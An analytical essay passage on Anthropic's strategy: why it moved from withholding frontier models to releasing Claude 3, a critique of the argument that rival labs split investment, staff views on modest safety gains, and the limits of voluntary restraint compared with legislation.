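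The pitch deck and the history of GPT-3 support the view that Anthropic planned to lead. The decision to withhold the first Claude counts against it, as do the nearly two years in which Anthropic's releases trailed on Epoch's index. Hao's reporting suggests a way to reconcile this evidence. Amodei reportedly wanted OpenAI to scale quickly and release later, which is close to the policy that Gwern says he described in 2022. The founders probably intended all along to train models at or near the frontier, and after ChatGPT they gave up only their restraint about releasing them.

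### A constant aim

Some Anthropic staff see no reversal. Hubinger, for example, remembers early talk of holding back as general thinking about strategy. The company's stated purpose has also changed very little. In 2022 Amodei wanted to do safety research on models close to the best, and in 2026 Anthropic told investors it planned to remain at the frontier. Amodei told Patel in 2023 that part of the plan was "paradoxically to make other organizations more like us", which is still the idea behind the race to the top.

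A constant aim would explain why insiders weren't surprised by Claude 3 and why Anthropic never announced a change. But an aim as broad as making AI safer fits almost any decision about releases, so it doesn't explain why Amodei treated a lead as a reason for secrecy in 2022 and as a valuable asset in 2026. People who had relied on Anthropic's restraint also had reason to complain when it ended, whatever the company's ultimate aim.

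A combination of these explanations fits the evidence best. The founders wanted to train frontier models from the start, and ChatGPT removed their main reason for keeping such models private. After that, competition and a growing business made each further step easier to justify. Anthropic's belief in a race to the top is probably sincere, but it was also very convenient for a company that needed to sell its best models.

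### Did Claude 3 split the money?

Some people defended the Claude 3 launch by arguing that it slowed OpenAI down. According to *Anthropic AI made the right call*, a company with a monopoly on the best AI could charge high prices, so investors would invest heavily in it. If several companies have similar products, investors can't tell who will win and expect lower profits. Instead of giving OpenAI *X* billion dollars, they might give OpenAI and Anthropic *X*/3 billion each.

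Total investment would then fall by a third, and the largest single budget by two-thirds. But the result depends on the invented fraction. If each company gets a share *s* of what the monopolist would have received, the total is

2*sX*,

which is smaller than *X* only if *s* is below one half. A second strong company may also attract investors who would never have backed the first. Anthropic alone had raised $141 billion by mid-2026, which doesn't look like half of a shrinking pot, though AI's commercial success would have drawn in a lot of money anyway.

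Another worry was that having more leading companies would make an agreement to stop harder to reach. The defence's answer was that such an agreement was unlikely. Two and a half years later, Amodei was asking for coordination among the leading companies.

The main reply was that this defence didn't address whether Anthropic had misled people, which many critics cared about more than whether Claude 3 was dangerous. In a poll that participants discussed, most respondents didn't think the launch had increased the risk from AI. One critic objected to treating this result as approval, because a company can break its word without doing any other harm. The critic is right, and the argument about investment is irrelevant to that complaint.

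### Accepting the course despite doubts

Karnofsky wants "the most risk reduction we can get per unit of business pain". In his view, burdensome rules that achieve little distract safety staff from more important work, tempt people to satisfy only the letter of the rule, and turn others against safety in general. He also doubts that the world must either adopt dramatically better safety measures or face near-certain disaster, so he thinks modest improvements are worth having.

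His main example is the safeguards against chemical and biological weapons that the scaling policy pushed Anthropic to build, though he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, joined Anthropic in late 2025 to work on Claude's character. When he announced the move, he wrote that companies like Anthropic were building something with a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future. He thought neither Anthropic nor anyone else had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He took the job because he thought he could do useful work there, which didn't require believing that Anthropic's whole strategy was right.

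Both men work for Anthropic, so neither is neutral, but they have been unusually frank about its weaknesses. They disagree with critics such as Mowshowitz largely about how much modest improvements are worth. A careful company at the frontier may do more good than harm if somewhat better safeguards noticeably reduce the danger. But if only far stricter measures would be enough, Anthropic's improvements achieve little, and the time lost to a faster race matters much more.

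### Relying on voluntary restraint

Whichever explanation is right, anyone who made plans in 2022 assuming Anthropic would hold back its best models would have been wrong within two years. Even if the founders were sincere, outsiders could not safely rely on the stance, because a company can change its mind when its rivals move.

Voluntary measures have worked best where Anthropic could adopt them alone without giving up much. Anthropic says it implemented its ASL-3 safeguards at reasonable cost, and they are still in place. Keeping its promise to pause could have meant losing its place at the frontier, and the company withdrew the promise before it ever had to act on it. Some protections may be beyond any single company. Anthropic cites a report from RAND, a research organisation, which found that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers isn't currently possible and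 will probably need help from national security agencies.

Karnofsky wrote that he didn't think either the old or the new scaling policy could keep risks low on a voluntary basis. Amodei also wants laws, but The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants companies to set standards together in the meantime, because legislation takes time and AI is advancing quickly. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who has proposed a ban on superintelligence, responded to Amodei's November essay by saying that "Laws are better" than blog posts.

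Voluntary measures can still help legislators by showing what is practical. If embedded evaluators and a 14-day wait work at Anthropic, rival companies will find it harder to claim that a law requiring them is unworkable.
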